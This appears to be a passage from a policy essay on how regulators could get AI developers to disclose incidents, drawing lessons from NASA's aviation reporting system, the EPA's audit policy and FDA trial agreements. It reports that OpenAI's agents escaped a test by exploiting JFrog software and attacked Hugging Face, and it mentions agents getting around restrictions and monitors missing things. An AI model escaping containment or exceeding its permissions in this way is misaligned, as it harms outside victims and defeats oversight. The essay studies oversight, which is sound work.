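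An existing relationship also made it easier for OpenAI to notify Hugging Face. OpenAI was a customer and had contacted the company on 17 July to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data, so it knew whom to call three days later. OpenAI was similarly quick to notify JFrog, whose software its agents had exploited to get out. It told JFrog about one weakness on 6 July, a day after finding that agents had taken over the system, even though no victim was about to make it public. The software industry has well-established ways to report such weaknesses, and a company can use them without admitting much about its own failures. Notifying a foreign government requires finding the right agency and getting lawyers to agree on the wording, which can take time even when nobody wants to hide anything.

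Legal duties explain less about why OpenAI disclosed the incidents. California's definition of a reportable incident probably didn't cover either one, and the New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force. European law may have encouraged OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, but it didn't require the company to publish an account the day after making the connection.

The expected penalty explains even less. A guaranteed fine of $1 million would hardly matter to a company of OpenAI's size, and an uncertain one would matter less. The AI Office can impose much larger fines, but it gained that power on 2 August, after OpenAI had published its first account. It had the power when OpenAI took at least ten days to notify Australia, so the possibility of European fines evidently did not make that notice prompt.

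Two incidents are too few to separate these causes, because several differed at once. OpenAI was also busy in August with the investigation of the first incident, which may have slowed its response to the second. But if exposure by the victim was the main reason for speed, a reporting law matters most for incidents that victims can't detect. Regulators could make exposure more likely by helping victims trace an intrusion to its source. The public can already report critical incidents to the California office, and will be able to in the other two states, but officials don't have to review these reports.

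Developers and governments could easily address the other likely cause by agreeing in advance on a list of government contacts to call, at any hour, when an agent enters a public system. The list wouldn't help if a developer wanted to stay silent, but it would remove a common excuse for being slow.

### A partial report, then a full one

An early report is most useful when someone can act on it before the investigation ends. On 20 July, OpenAI knew only that its agents had probably been involved and had obtained certain login details. That was enough for OpenAI and Hugging Face to see that they were investigating the same attack. If OpenAI had waited until its technical report was ready, Hugging Face would have gone without this information for another 37 days, unless it had identified OpenAI on its own.

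Even a weak suspicion can justify an early warning, as an invented example shows. A developer suspects that its agents have stolen passwords from another company. If they have, there is a 4 per cent chance each day that someone misuses the passwords, at a cost of $50 million, until the victim changes them. A full report would take 34 days longer than an early warning, and over that time the chance of misuse reaches 75 per cent, for an expected cost of about $38 million. If the suspicion is wrong, an early warning makes the other company spend $2 million on needless checks. The developer should therefore give the warning if it thinks the chance of a theft is above about 5 per cent.

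The case for an early report is weaker if the danger has passed and nobody needs to act. A developer might then do better to spend a few weeks establishing the facts, since a mistaken first account can harm people it wrongly blames or lead a regulator to restrict the wrong model. But the developer usually can't be sure the danger has passed until it has investigated, and the victim may have information that would show whether it has.

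California's law makes early reports somewhat safer for developers. It doesn't punish a false statement about catastrophic risk if the statement was reasonable in the circumstances and the developer made it in good faith. This protects a developer that gets some facts wrong in its first report, but not one whose report shows that it broke its own framework.

A partial report can also become an excuse for delay. Under all three state laws, a developer can file a short first report and "may" file an amended one if it learns more. A company can therefore meet the deadline with a brief description and never explain the cause. It can also choose which facts to put in the first report, and the public will judge it on those facts until the second report arrives. In July OpenAI promised a technical report "in the coming weeks", but no state law set a date for it or specified what it had to contain.

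OpenAI published a detailed report and had two AI safety research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, independently examine its models' behaviour. The Hugging Face disclosure is therefore a fairly good example of a partial account followed by a fuller one, but Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed to matters that OpenAI still hadn't disclosed. OpenAI said in its report that it was separately reviewing how it responds when its models misbehave during training and testing.

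The state laws would work better if they required a second report by a fixed date, as the European Code does. New York may be able to add this without a new law, because its office can make rules that require more information after a critical incident. The first report could stay short, but it should state when anyone at the company first saw a sign of the problem. If OpenAI had disclosed this on 21 July, the alert of 27 June would have become known more than a month earlier.

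## Aviation safety reports: an intermediary and protection from penalties

American pilots who make a dangerous mistake can report it to NASA instead of to their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes their names before passing anything on, and the FAA usually waives the penalty if they report in time. This 50-year-old system collects the kind of early warnings that OpenAI's staff received before the Hugging Face attack, and that the AI incident laws mostly don't cover.

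### Why the FAA gave up its own scheme

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its way into Dulles Airport, near Washington, after the crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Everyone on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. According to *ASRS*, a NASA paper from about 2002, the United crew told their company, which warned all its pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

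The FAA started a reporting scheme the following May. Its announcement, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975), acknowledged that people were keeping quiet because they feared punishment. The FAA promised to take no disciplinary action against anyone involved in a violation if one of them reported it within five days. But the reports went to the FAA, which would withhold names only on written request and only as far as the law allowed.

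William Reynard recalls in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that pilots and others in aviation soon had misgivings about giving such information to the FAA, which could punish them. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which Reynard directed, opened on 15 April 1976 to replace the scheme. The FAA asked NASA to run it because NASA had no power to punish anyone, and NASA wanted the data for its research on human error.

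The FAA's first promise was generous, but the agency would still have held the evidence if it changed its mind. Under the new system, the FAA never receives the evidence in a form it can use against the reporter. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, quotes a later director, Linda Connell, who thought it helped that the rules named NASA as the recipient rather than an unspecified third party.

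### A report's path

Anyone in aviation can send a report online or by post. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, staff stamp the report with the date and time, and two analysts read it within five working days. If it describes a hazard that needs fixing, they can send an alert, without names, to whoever has the authority to act. They also combine reports of the same event and choose some for detailed study.

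For these reports, an analyst may telephone the reporter to clear up details. NASA then returns the strip of the form with the reporter's name as proof of filing and keeps no copy of it. It removes other identifying details, adds the coded report to a public database and destroys the original. Reynard notes that analysts can't check a report by contacting other people, so an alert describes an alleged hazard rather than a confirmed one.

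NASA has no power to correct a hazard itself. In 2023 it sent an alert about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport. The airport replied that the markings met the standards, but that it would enlarge a painted cross and move it closer to the runway. In its first three months, the system received 1,464 reports and issued 130 alert bulletins (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976). The FAA and others replied to 108 of the bulletins and were acting on 70.

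The system received about 400 reports a month at first. It now usually receives more than 10,000 a month and has received over 2.3 million in total, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). February 2026 was below the usual level, with 8,846 reports and 36 alerts. NASA can't study every report closely. The FAA's *Business Rules* for the data state that fewer than 20 per cent enter the database. In an older interview with InvestigateWest, Connell said funding had been flat since 1997 while reports kept reaching record numbers.

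### What the waiver covers

Reynard distinguishes two protections. The first prevents the FAA from using a report, or anything derived from it, to punish someone. The second is the waiver, which spares the reporter a penalty even if the FAA learns of the violation some other way. He thinks a reporting system could start without the waiver but not without the first protection.

The current conditions come from the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021).

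| | 1975 scheme | Current system |
|---|---|---|
| Report goes to | FAA | NASA |
| Time limit | 5 days after the incident | 10 days after the violation, or after the person knew or should have known of it |
| Who escapes a penalty | Anyone involved | The person who reported |
| Excluded conduct | Crimes, accidents, recklessness, gross negligence, wilful misconduct | Crimes, accidents, deliberate violations, cases that show a lack of competence |
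| Earlier violations | No condition | No FAA finding of a violation in the previous five years |

NASA forwards reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the accident investigators, and it sends both to the FAA, with the reporter's name attached. For other reports, the FAA may still record a violation, but it imposes no fine or suspension. The recorded violation counts against the pilot for the next five years, so a pilot who keeps breaking the rules can't rely on this protection.

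The FAA tightened the waiver in July 1979 after a dispute over whether reporters needed one. Reynard believes that keeping the broader version would eventually have ended both the waiver and the programme. A regulator may stop supporting a safe harbour that protects too much.

The FAA states that there has been no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management. That record probably reassures a nervous pilot more than the wording of the rules does, and a new intermediary for AI would not have such a record.

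### When the company and the regulator review reports together

Later programs, called Aviation Safety Action Programs, don't use an intermediary. Employees report to a committee of the FAA, their employer and usually their union. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, if all three agree to accept a report, the FAA generally takes no action against the employee, and the committee decides how to correct the problem. If they reject it, the employee may face enforcement.

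The committee knows the company and its equipment, so unlike NASA, it can design a specific remedy. But *ASRS* warns that companies may suppress information that would embarrass them or help a competitor. If companies don't share their reports more widely, other airlines learn nothing from them, as happened before the TWA crash.

In 2009 the Transportation Department's Inspector General criticised the FAA's management of these programmes, calling them "a missed opportunity", according to AVweb's *Report Critiques FAA Oversight Of Aviation Safety Action Program*. The FAA had no central database in which to look for trends and had not made clear which incidents to exclude. Such exclusions mattered in January 2006, when a mechanic died during an engine test in El Paso and the two pilots asked within 24 hours for the accident to be accepted into their airline's programme.

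American and Delta had earlier withdrawn from their programmes amid concern that pilots were being punished despite having reported, AVweb reports. A 2010 report by the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that fear of sanctions and the cost of equipment kept airlines, especially smaller ones, out of voluntary programmes. The FAA didn't know why particular airlines had stayed out.

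The number of reports also does not show whether safety is improving. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) records a fall from 210 reports in January to 146 in June among the charter operators in its programme. The foundation suggests that better safety performance, the season or lower participation may explain the fall. In its *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview*, it planned to watch for "Reporting Fatigue". NASA's data have the same weakness because people choose what to report. The reports are therefore not a representative sample of incidents, although *ASRS* notes that some people treat them as one.

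The FAA also tried an arrangement for companies, which is closer to what an AI developer would need. Airlines that disclosed a safety problem avoided a fine if they corrected it in a way the FAA approved. In 1992, the GAO supported the aim in *Aviation Safety* but doubted that airlines had enough incentive to take part, and criticised the FAA's "hands-off" oversight. In 2020, the GAO was still recommending that the FAA evaluate whether its Compliance Program, which often replaces penalties with corrective action, was meeting its goals.

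### How large a discount makes reporting worthwhile

Kaplow and Shavell showed in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) that reducing the penalty for those who report their own violations need not make breaking the rules cheaper. Suppose the regulator detects one violation in five and fines the violator 100. Someone who stays silent pays 20 on average. If the regulator charges 19 to those who report, a violator who cares only about the average cost will report.

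The discount hardly weakens deterrence. A company that would gain 15 from a violation is deterred whether the cost is 19 or 20, and one that would gain 30 goes ahead either way. Only companies that would gain between 19 and 20 behave differently, and a smaller discount would shrink that group.

Kaplow and Shavell identify two benefits of self-reporting. The regulator doesn't have to find the violators who report, so if an investigation costs 10, a thousand reports save up to 10,000. Violators who dislike risk also prefer paying 19 for certain to a one-in-five chance of paying 100. The regulator still has to investigate those who stay silent, because without that threat nobody would pay the 19. For AI, the more important benefit is often that others can change their passwords or repair their software sooner.

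The discount has to be larger when detection is less likely, and larger still if reporting brings other harms, such as bad press or lawsuits. In the last column of this table, those harms total 5 for a company that reports and 0 for one that stays silent.

| Chance of detection | Expected fine if silent | Sanction that makes reporting worthwhile | The same, if reporting also costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
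| 20% | 20 | Below 20 | Below 15 |
| 10% | 10 | Below 10 | Below 5 |
| 1% | 1 | Below 1 | A reward of more than 4 |

In the bottom row, even a complete waiver isn't enough. Paying the company to report would work in theory, but would be hard to defend in public and might tempt companies to stage cheap incidents. The regulator could instead raise the fine for silence. At a 1 per cent chance of detection, a fine of 2,500 raises the expected cost of silence to 25, so a reporting sanction of 19 works again, even with the other costs. But a fine can't exceed what the law allows or the company can pay, so at some point the regulator has to improve its chances of detection.

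NASA's system avoids the problem, which arises in Kaplow and Shavell's model because a violator who reports turns itself in. A pilot who reports to NASA loses almost nothing, because the FAA doesn't learn from NASA who made the mistake. If the FAA finds out some other way, the pilot can show the returned strip to avoid a penalty. Filing is therefore worth a few minutes' work even when detection is very unlikely. The FAA loses the chance to punish, but only for inadvertent mistakes, which penalties do relatively little to prevent.

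### Companies that report themselves

Under an audit policy introduced in 1995 and revised in 2000, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reduces penalties for companies that disclose their own violations. A company has to find the violation voluntarily, disclose it within 21 days, and generally correct it within 60. It must find and disclose the violation before the EPA or someone else would probably have found it. Repeated violations and those that cause serious harm don't qualify.

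A company that meets all the conditions does not pay the part of the penalty based on the violation's seriousness. If it found the problem by chance rather than through a systematic check, that part falls by 75 per cent. In either case, the EPA may still recover whatever the company saved by breaking the rules. Suppose a factory saves $200,000 by delaying the installation of a filter. If the EPA recovers the $200,000 but waives the rest of the penalty, the factory has no reason to delay and still has a reason to report the violation. An AI regulator could do something similar with a developer that saved money by skipping a required test.

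*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) examined whether disclosure under this policy was a sign of real effort. Companies that disclosed violations and committed to self-policing later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators had shifted inspections away from these companies, and the results suggest this was reasonable. But the companies chose to disclose, so some may have been improving anyway.

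*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) found that companies were more likely to keep such commitments when regulators watched them closely, and less likely to when they had made them under an explicit threat of sanctions. Anthropic's promises of 30 June, made as the government lifted its controls on Fable 5, look more like the second case. Regulators should probably reward disclosure with smaller penalties before rewarding it with fewer inspections.

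The policy seems to have prompted disclosure of mostly minor violations. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, found that the typical disclosed violation concerned reporting or record-keeping, and that disclosed violations were minor compared with those the EPA found itself. This may be because the other consequences of disclosing a serious violation are far worse than the fine the EPA waives, as the bottom row of the table suggests.

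### What would work for AI developers

This is also the main difficulty with a safe harbour for AI companies. A California penalty is at most $1 million, so a waiver is worth no more than that, and only $200,000 if the chance of detection is one in five. Restricting a major model costs a company far more. Even in 1975, when the FAA waived discipline for everyone involved, it kept the right to take any corrective action that safety required. An AI regulator would have to do the same, so companies would still fear restriction.

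Hiding the source of a report is also harder with AI developers. In February 2026, airline and air taxi pilots alone sent NASA 4,695 reports, so a report without names could have come from any of thousands of people. CAISI has testing agreements with five developers, so someone who reads that a leading developer's agents escaped from a test has a one-in-five chance of guessing which developer it was, even without knowing the date or the number of agents. Removing enough detail to protect the company could also remove the information that would help others prevent the same failure.

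NASA's system also works best with many reports of small mistakes. Reynard writes that reports which look trivial alone can together reveal an important underlying problem. But a developer's most important disclosure may be a single finding, such as that its model gives real help with a biological weapon. Officials can't act on that finding without knowing which model it concerns, so it should be treated like the crimes and accidents that NASA passes on with names attached.

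The aviation model transfers better to small failures, which do occur in AI. For example, agents get around a restriction, a monitoring system misses something, or staff restart a test too soon. Engineers could report such events to an outside body without naming their employer, and the body could warn every developer whose tests rely on the same software. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI told JFrog that OpenAI's agents had exploited a weakness in JFrog's software. Other companies running agents behind that software would presumably have wanted a warning too.

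The FAA can promise not to suspend a pilot's licence, but an engineer fears losing a job, and no regulator's waiver prevents that. Only a few people may know about a given test, so the employer could guess who reported it. Employee protections in California and Illinois would help, but they cover substantial dangers from catastrophic risks, not minor failures like those that make up most aviation reports.

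The joint committees don't depend on anonymity, so they might suit a handful of large developers better. The regulator would learn of a failure early, and the company would have a vote on the remedy. But few AI companies have a union to fill the committee's third seat, so most would first have to let their staff choose a representative.

Several recent proposals borrow parts of these systems. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman et al., 2025) calls for standard reports of flaws in AI systems, legal safe harbours for outside researchers who find them, and a way to pass reports to all the companies affected. These measures would make others more likely to find a developer's weakness, and so make staying silent riskier for the developer. They would not protect the developer itself, but the safe harbours suggested at the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* would,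 as would the Institute for Law & AI's proposal that the European AI Office treat full reporting as a sign of good faith.

A safe harbour for developers could reasonably copy the EPA's conditions, including the deadlines and the exclusion of repeated failures. Under a 21-day limit, OpenAI's notice to Australia on 10 September would have qualified only if the company had discovered the Medicare incident on or after 20 August. The period should start once the company has good reason to believe an incident has happened, as in New York and Illinois.

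Finding an equivalent of NASA would be difficult. CAISI has the technical skill and can't punish anyone, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which suspended Fable 5. An agency outside that department would be easier to trust, particularly if a statute barred it from passing names to officials who can restrict a model. The agency would also need enough money to read the reports it received. A developer that sent a warning and got no reply would have little reason to send another. For the same reason, Reynard's staff answered every report within days, often with a personal note.

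## Drug trials: binding agreements between regulator and company

Drug companies share information about their products with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for years because they can't sell a new drug in the United States without its approval. They also get something in return at almost every step.

### One drug's path

Suppose a company has a compound that looks promising in animals. Human trials usually run in three phases, from small safety studies to large tests of whether the drug works.

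| Step | What the company reveals | What it gets back |
|---|---|---|
| Application to begin human trials | Animal results, manufacturing details, trial plan | Permission to start after 30 days unless the FDA objects |
| Safety reports during trials | Serious, unexpected reactions within 15 days, or 7 if fatal or life-threatening | Little beyond permission to continue |
| Meeting after phase 2 | Early evidence that the drug works, plans for phase 3 | Advice before the most expensive trials |
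| Rolling submission (some drugs for serious conditions) | Finished parts of the final application | A possible early start to the review |
| Complete application | All the evidence | Approval, or a letter listing what is wrong |

Under the 30-day rule, a company can start a trial if the FDA doesn't respond in time, so it doesn't lose months waiting for a reply. If the agency puts a trial on hold, it has to explain why.

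The disclosures grow as the drug advances, whereas in the instalment model they had to shrink. The FDA can receive the most important evidence last because the company needs approval and can't get it without completing the final step. During the process, the company can also get a written commitment from the FDA that serves some of the same purpose as the collateral in Neher's model.

### What the FDA promises in writing

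In a special protocol assessment, the FDA agrees that the design of a particular trial could support approval. Congress provided for these agreements in 1997. According to the FDA's guidance, *Special Protocol Assessment* (2018), a company normally meets officials first. It then submits a detailed plan for one trial, with specific questions, before the trial begins. The FDA aims to complete 90 per cent of reviews within 45 days. If it doesn't agree, it gives reasons, and the company can revise the plan or run the trial anyway.

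The agreement covers the main features of the trial's design, including the dose, the planned analysis and the end point, which is the result used to judge whether the drug works. It doesn't guarantee approval, because the results may be poor or the rest of the application may be inadequate.

By law, the agreement "shall not be changed after the testing begins", with two exceptions. The company can consent to a change in writing, or the director of the reviewing division can find that "a substantial scientific issue essential to determining the safety or effectiveness of the drug" was identified after testing began. For example, new data might cast doubt on the end point or reveal a danger in similar drugs.

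The FDA may also rescind an agreement if the company made false statements or left out facts that undermine the trial's design, which gives the company a reason to be candid. Before rescinding, the director sends the company written reasons and offers a meeting. The company can appeal within the agency.

The FDA's drug centre made more than 1,000 of these agreements between 1997 and 2016 and rescinded fewer than 1 per cent. In a sworn statement, *Declaration of Curtis Rosebraugh*, FDA official Rosebraugh (2015) gives a similar rate of ten rescissions among about 1,000 agreements, but says the agency made all those agreements in seven years.

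### Vascepa

One of the ten concerned Vascepa, a drug that Amarin makes from fish oil. In 2012 the FDA approved it for people with very high levels of triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. Amarin also wanted to sell it to people with moderately high levels who already took statins, which lower cholesterol. Treating these patients was meant to prevent heart attacks and other cardiovascular events, but a trial that counts such events takes years. The FDA agreed that a shorter trial, called ANCHOR, could measure triglycerides instead. ANCHOR met its goal in 2011, and Amarin applied for the wider use in February 2013.

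Meanwhile, three large trials of other drugs had tested the assumption behind the agreement. In each, patients who took a second drug with a statin had lower triglycerides, but the trial didn't show that they had fewer cardiovascular events. Results from the largest trial, which had 25,673 patients, came out in March 2013, a month after Amarin applied.

In October an outside panel voted 9 to 2 against approving the wider use before Amarin finished REDUCE-IT, a trial that did count cardiovascular events. The FDA then rescinded the ANCHOR agreement. FDAnews' *FDA Pulls Amarin’s SPA for Vascepa Trial, Casting Further Doubt on sNDA* (2013) called the decision a surprise and noted that Amarin had already cut staff after the vote. The company's shares fell 15 per cent in early after-hours trading, according to BioCentury's *FDA says Amarin's ANCHOR endpoint no longer sufficient* (2013). They fell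 another 24 per cent in January, when the agency declined to reinstate the agreement. Amarin's later appeals also failed.

Amarin argued that the panel would have favoured approval if the FDA had asked it about the use that the agreement supported. The company had some cause for complaint, since it had run the promised trial and got the promised result. But this wasn't holdup by the test suggested earlier, because the law had always allowed the FDA to withdraw if new science undermined an end point.

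The FDA eventually applied the same reasoning to two rival drugs, Niaspan and Trilipix, and withdrew approval for their use with statins. But Niaspan's label still included that use in March 2015, 17 months after Amarin lost its agreement, so Amarin could fairly say that the new evidence had hurt it sooner than its competitors.

Amarin sued in 2015 for the right to tell doctors about an unapproved use of its drug Vascepa. A federal court ruled that it could, as long as what it said was truthful, and the FDA accepted the ruling in a settlement the next year, according to RAPS's *FDA, Amarin Propose to Settle*. In December 2019 the FDA approved Vascepa to reduce cardiovascular risk in certain patients with raised triglycerides. The Hospitalist (2019) reports that the decision rested mainly on REDUCE-IT, a trial of 8,179 patients.

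With hindsight, keeping the agreement might have given some patients an effective drug six years earlier. In 2013, though, the FDA knew only that three trials had failed to support the end point. If it had approved Vascepa anyway, it would have had little reason to refuse the next drug that lowered triglycerides but did nothing for the heart. Amarin might also have struggled to finish REDUCE-IT, since patients have less reason to risk getting a placebo once their doctors can prescribe the drug.

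### The price of an exception

A hypothetical example shows how an exception for new evidence can be worth having. A trial costs $100 million and has an even chance of success. If it succeeds and the regulator accepts the end point, the drug earns $300 million. If the company sees only a 60 per cent chance of acceptance, its expected revenue is $90 million, so it doesn't run the trial. A binding agreement raises expected revenue to $150 million, so the company runs it.

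Suppose that one agreed end point in a hundred turns out to be worthless, and that approving a useless drug costs patients $2 billion. Without an exception, each agreement would cost patients $10 million on average. An exception for worthless end points would avoid that cost and lower the company's expected earnings by only $1.5 million. The company would still run the trial as long as it thought the chance of rescission was below one in three.

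The danger is that the regulator uses the exception too freely, or that companies expect it to. BIO (2016), a biotechnology trade group, asked the FDA to clarify what counts as a substantial scientific issue. FDA Law Blog's *FDA Revises Guidance on Special Protocol Assessments, Attempts to Reduce Uncertainty* argues that each rescission makes the agreements less valuable, particularly when a trial is nearly or fully complete. By then the company has spent its money on the trial, and it bears most of the cost of the new evidence. A regulator could offset some of that cost by giving the company priority when it returns with a better trial.

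### Publishing the rejection letters

The FDA has traditionally kept applications confidential during review, often without confirming that they existed. When it refused a drug, it sent the company a "complete response letter" listing the deficiencies. According to Goodwin's *FDA's Push for Radical Transparency* (2025), it published these letters only after it had approved the drug. If it never approved the drug, outsiders had to rely largely on the company's account of the refusal.

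In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 letters about drugs it had since approved, though *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy* (Wicks and Butler, 2025) notes that most were already public. In September the agency went further, releasing 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and saying it would publish new ones promptly. *FDA Publishes Over 200 Complete Response Letters in Bid for Transparency* (Healthcare Purchasing News, 2025) reports that one aim was to stop companies from misrepresenting why the agency had refused to approve their drugs.

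Rivals and investors can now learn much more about a company's problems from a refusal. The FDA removed trade secrets from the July letters, but DLA Piper's *CRLs made public* (2025) notes that such letters often contain highly sensitive information. The September letters dated from 2024 onwards, so some companies had applied, and disclosed information to the agency, when they could still expect a refusal to stay private.

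Drug companies can't respond to publication by telling the FDA much less, because they would risk losing approval, though they may wait longer before applying. But an AI developer in a voluntary scheme could stop taking part. Publication also has benefits, since other companies learn which trials fail and the public can check whether the regulator treats companies alike. An AI regulator could get most of these benefits by announcing its publication rules in advance and applying them only to later submissions.

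### Why AI is harder

The need for approval gives drug companies a reason to produce evidence as well as share it. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that companies researched how their drugs worked because they couldn't enter the market otherwise, whereas large technology firms can budget for fines. AI developers in Europe don't need approval to release a model, and the American order of June 2026 disclaims any licensing power. A developer can also profit from using an unreleased model in its own research, while a drug company has no comparable use for an unapproved drug.

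Drug review is also slow by the standards of AI. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an article in the newsletter Out of Control, puts the development of a typical drug at 10 to 15 years and the life of many AI models at 10 to 15 months. A 45-day wait for an agreement is about 1 per cent of the drug's development time but about 12 per cent of the model's life. To keep the wait to 1 per cent of the model's life, the regulator would have to answer in under four days. Developers also change a model's safeguards between releases, sometimes within weeks, so an approval may soon describe an outdated version of the product.

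The larger obstacle is that AI has few agreed end points. In *What Should Be Done* (Hyperdimensional, June 2026), the former White House AI adviser Dean Ball argued that nobody in the administration knew what a powerful model had to achieve before they would be comfortable with its release, so officials would keep saying no. Under the FDA's 30-day rule, by contrast, a trial may go ahead unless the agency objects. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal modelled partly on nuclear safety rules, would give federal agencies six months to publish a common scale of hazards, with required safeguards for each level.

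A developer and a regulator could make narrower agreements sooner. They might agree on a test of whether a model helps novices with a particular laboratory task, the number of participants, and the result that would call for stronger safeguards. Such an agreement would have to cover a short period. If new evidence has a 5 per cent chance each month of undermining the test, a three-year agreement has a 16 per cent chance of remaining valid throughout, compared with 86 per cent for a three-month agreement. Three months may be long enough, because testing a model takes weeks.

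The agreement would also have to bind the right officials. A special protocol assessment binds the FDA division that reviews the drug, but an agreement with CAISI alone would not have prevented the export controls on Claude Fable 5.

### The dispute over an FDA for AI

Supporters of approval before release argue that some harms are too large to put right. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* points out that insurance and compensation funds depend on someone being able to pay for the damage, which no one could do after an existential catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped create modern AI, called for an FDA-style system in October 2026. According to IT之家's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), he said that persuading the FDA to approve a drug takes about a billion dollars' worth of work and that AI should face at least a similar requirement.

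*US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models* (Turan, 2026) reports that Amodei also wants mandatory testing and a government power to block or reverse releases, though he would model it on aviation regulation. *Certified Safe* (2024) says governments should seriously consider requiring approval for frontier AI, but recommends that they first make several preparations.

The best-supported argument against copying the FDA is that delay can harm patients. Out of Control's article notes that the agency approved propranolol, a heart drug, three years after it became available in Europe, and took another ten years to approve it for high blood pressure. Officials are blamed when an approved drug harms people, but seldom when people die waiting for one. The regulator in the one-shot disclosure game restricted for much the same reason. The article adds that large companies can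 survive a slow review more easily than start-ups can, and that a general-purpose model has far more uses than a drug.

Ball, in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, doubts that one agency could understand all the risks of such a technology, or that anyone should trust it with so much power. Limiting approval to a few severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons, would answer part of this objection. It would also delay fewer models, because most would not need a full review. But the regulator would still need some information from every leading developer to find out which models posed those dangers.

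The American government has moved away from the idea of regulating AI like drugs. In the spring of 2026 Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said it might require proof that AI models are safe before release, "just like an FDA drug". By July an outgoing White House adviser had ruled out formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026).

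The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes FDA-style approval for AI but thinks the government's informal vetting may be worse. The FDA has to decide on technical grounds, through an established process that companies can partly predict. An approval requirement alone would give AI developers a stronger reason to produce evidence, but would also give the regulator more power to delay or refuse a release after seeing that evidence. A legislature that creates such a power should therefore also adopt the deadlines, written agreements and appeals that limit the FDA's power.
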